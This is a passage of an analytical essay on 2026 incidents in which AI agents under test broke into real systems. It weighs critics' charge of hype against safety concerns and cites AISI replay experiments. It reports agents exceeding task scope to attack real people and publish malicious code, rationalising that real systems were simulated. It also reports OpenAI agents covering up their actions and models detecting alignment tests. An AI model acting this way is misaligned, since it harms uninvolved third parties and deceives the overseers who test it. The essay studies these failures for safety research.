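Much of the record supports them. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the test systems failed in different ways. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. Martin says nobody was monitoring the agents in any of these cases. Anthropic didn't discover its January incident until August. The company believes none of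 its four incidents would have occurred if the test systems had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's first explanation, on 30 July, was close to Gebru and Bender's. The company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Testers had told the models that they had no internet access, so, Anthropic said, the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. By 31 August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company was blaming both its security and its models. In September it also said it had been wrong to make such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

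The September investigation identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, or reading the evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, and recklessness, or continuing even when somebody might get hurt. For the malicious package, the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Early on, the model had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

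OpenAI's account changed in the same direction. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI still treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

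These revisions count against the marketing argument, because a badly configured network would worry customers less than a model that rationalizes attacking strangers. A critic could reply that a dangerous model supports Anthropic's call for industry-wide limits. But if both the dull explanation and the alarming one count as marketing, the argument can't help anyone decide which is true.

### What happened when researchers told the model the truth

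If Mythos 5 attacked the software maintainer, a real person, only because it had the wrong information, correcting that information should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by replaying the attack.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary to limit how much text it has to read. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words, such as "persona" for the maintainer, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The model then continued from the edited summary, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its commands.

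With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers also stopped to ask the model about the situation. Once they had added about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise, but giving the correct answer didn't change what it did.

Anthropic ran similar experiments on the malicious package, and the results depended heavily on how explicit a correction was and how recently the model had read it.

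| Attack replayed | What the researchers added | Where they put it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the maintainer | 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and uninvolved | Summary of earlier work | Attack continued in 25 of 25 runs |
| On the maintainer | The same, plus a section saying not to attack | Summary of earlier work | Attack continued in 3 of 25 runs |
| Malicious package | Hints that the internet was real | Latest results | No clear change |
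| Malicious package | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | Latest result | No uploads by the original route, but 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to upload |
| Malicious package | A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task | Latest message | 90% stopped at once |
| Malicious package | The same reminder | Three turns earlier | 40% stopped |

An explicit order or an unmistakable fact usually corrected Mythos 5, at least for a while. But each of Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of work, and an instruction that loses more than half its effect within three turns is a poor safeguard over that time. Even the order not to attack failed in 12% of runs, and with only 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

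The replay rules out the simplest version of the carelessness explanation. Bad security explains how the model reached a real person, but not why it carried on after reading that the person was real. The companies are still responsible, because a developer answers for how its model behaves as well as for the security of its tests, and Anthropic trained this model. Gebru and Bender's point about blame therefore holds even if the misalignment is real.

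The replay is also evidence against calling the models "rogue" if that means a machine with plans of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias probably came from training that rewarded finishing tasks, although they had no access to that training and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found that its models pursued no goal beyond the exercise and never tried to hide what they had done. That finding can't be extended to OpenAI's agents, which did try to cover up their actions.

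Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 other simulated exercises, each with outsiders the model was supposed to leave alone. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to them in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, so the July attack was not a fluke. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four models.

All this took place in simulations, which weakens the comparison between models. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might behave differently in a real network. Newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Researchers can't yet tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better detection of tests. In the replay of the original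 attack, Mythos 5 also started from a summary of a plan already under way, which may have made it more likely to continue.

Bender would object to describing any of this as belief or motivated reasoning, but the main result can be stated without those terms. The researchers changed the text that the model received, and it issued harmful commands at the same rate.

### Capable enough to do damage, too unreliable to trust

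Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, often gave absurd reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid justification. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, the model cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it cited the year, as it had in Anthropic's incident.

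A sceptic can fairly say this product can't work out what year it is, and a safety researcher can cite the same behaviour to say that it attacks people. Both descriptions can be true because a useful agent has to succeed nearly every time, as the figures on consistency showed, while an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into any given system. It would be a poor security tester, because it would miss about 19 weaknesses out of 20. But if it made 100 independent attempts, it would have a 99.4% chance of getting in at least once.

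The damage did not require superhuman ability either. In the incidents that Anthropic described in July, the models used basic techniques, such as taking advantage of weak passwords, and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. Gebru and Bender are right that nobody needs the word "superintelligence" to explain those cases. The incidents are still worrying because weak passwords are common.

Lack of ability sometimes prevented harm. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back in AISI's 100 exercises, the main explanation in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. For Opus 5 and several other models, it was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable version of Mythos 5 with the same faults would get past more of the practical obstacles. Someone who doubts the quality of a model therefore has a reason to fear it becoming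 more capable, unless its judgement improves too.

The two charges are compatible if "overhyped" means that the system doesn't dependably do what its sellers promise, and "dangerous" means that it can do serious damage if somebody gives it access. A company that sells such a system as a trustworthy worker makes the danger worse, because customers who believe the advertisement will hand over their passwords.

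### Claims that cannot both be true

Some of the critics' other claims do conflict. The interviewer in *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself* (In These Times) sums up Bender and Hanna's view of language models as "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete". If this describes how the models produce text, it is compatible with danger, since a program that predicts the next command can also run it. But if it means that the models can't do anything difficult, it contradicts the safety critics. It also undermines the charge of negligence, because a company can hardly be reckless for releasing a program that couldn't have hurt anyone.

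The claim that the models merely did what careless testers asked is similarly in tension with the claim that they disregard what people tell them. The first claim has some support in the original tests. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look for the hidden data, and AISI had not told its models to stay off the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The second claim better describes Mythos 5 in the replays, where the researchers supplied the missing facts and limits.

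Bender told KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". Kokotajlo could accept that about today's models, but his forecast of a rapid takeoff would still conflict with Marcus's view of language models. No security test can settle that dispute. A model that ignores the evidence and attacks a stranger shows poor judgement and some skill at hacking, but neither shows how fast the next model will improve.

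The last conflict is over whose advice politicians should take. *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Hanna and Bender's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, calls the people now advising leading Democrats "'AI safety' grifters". Legislators should ignore those advisers if warnings about powerful AI are a sales technique, but ignoring the warnings could be a terrible mistake if they are even partly right.

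### Do distant risks crowd out present ones?

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) tested the charge that warnings distract from present harms, using survey experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others saw headlines about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

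That is good evidence against crowding out in people's minds, at least in the short term. It doesn't show the effect of years of news coverage, or what happens where attention is scarce. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing an AI takeover can't also spend it on helping people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused benefits. To show crowding out there, someone would have to track hearings, grants and enforcement over time and find that work on catastrophic risk grew at the expense of the rest.

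Recent politics offers a hint at most. The break-ins were in the news for much of the summer and autumn, yet according to Hanna and Bender's podcast, American voters widely rejected AI boosters and new data centres in November. Evidently the frightening stories hadn't made those voters forget what was being built near their homes. The podcast criticises leading Democrats for responding by turning to the tech industry and safety advocates. Those politicians may have taken up a new worry without dropping the old one, and the criticism alone doesn't show whether they did.

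The break-ins also make it harder to divide risks into distant and present ones. Safety researchers study them as warnings of something worse, but an intruder has already entered a real security company's database, and fake accounts have already pestered a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. AISI (2026) now says that test systems must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That rule would protect people from today's careless testing even if forecasts of superintelligence turn out to be wrong.
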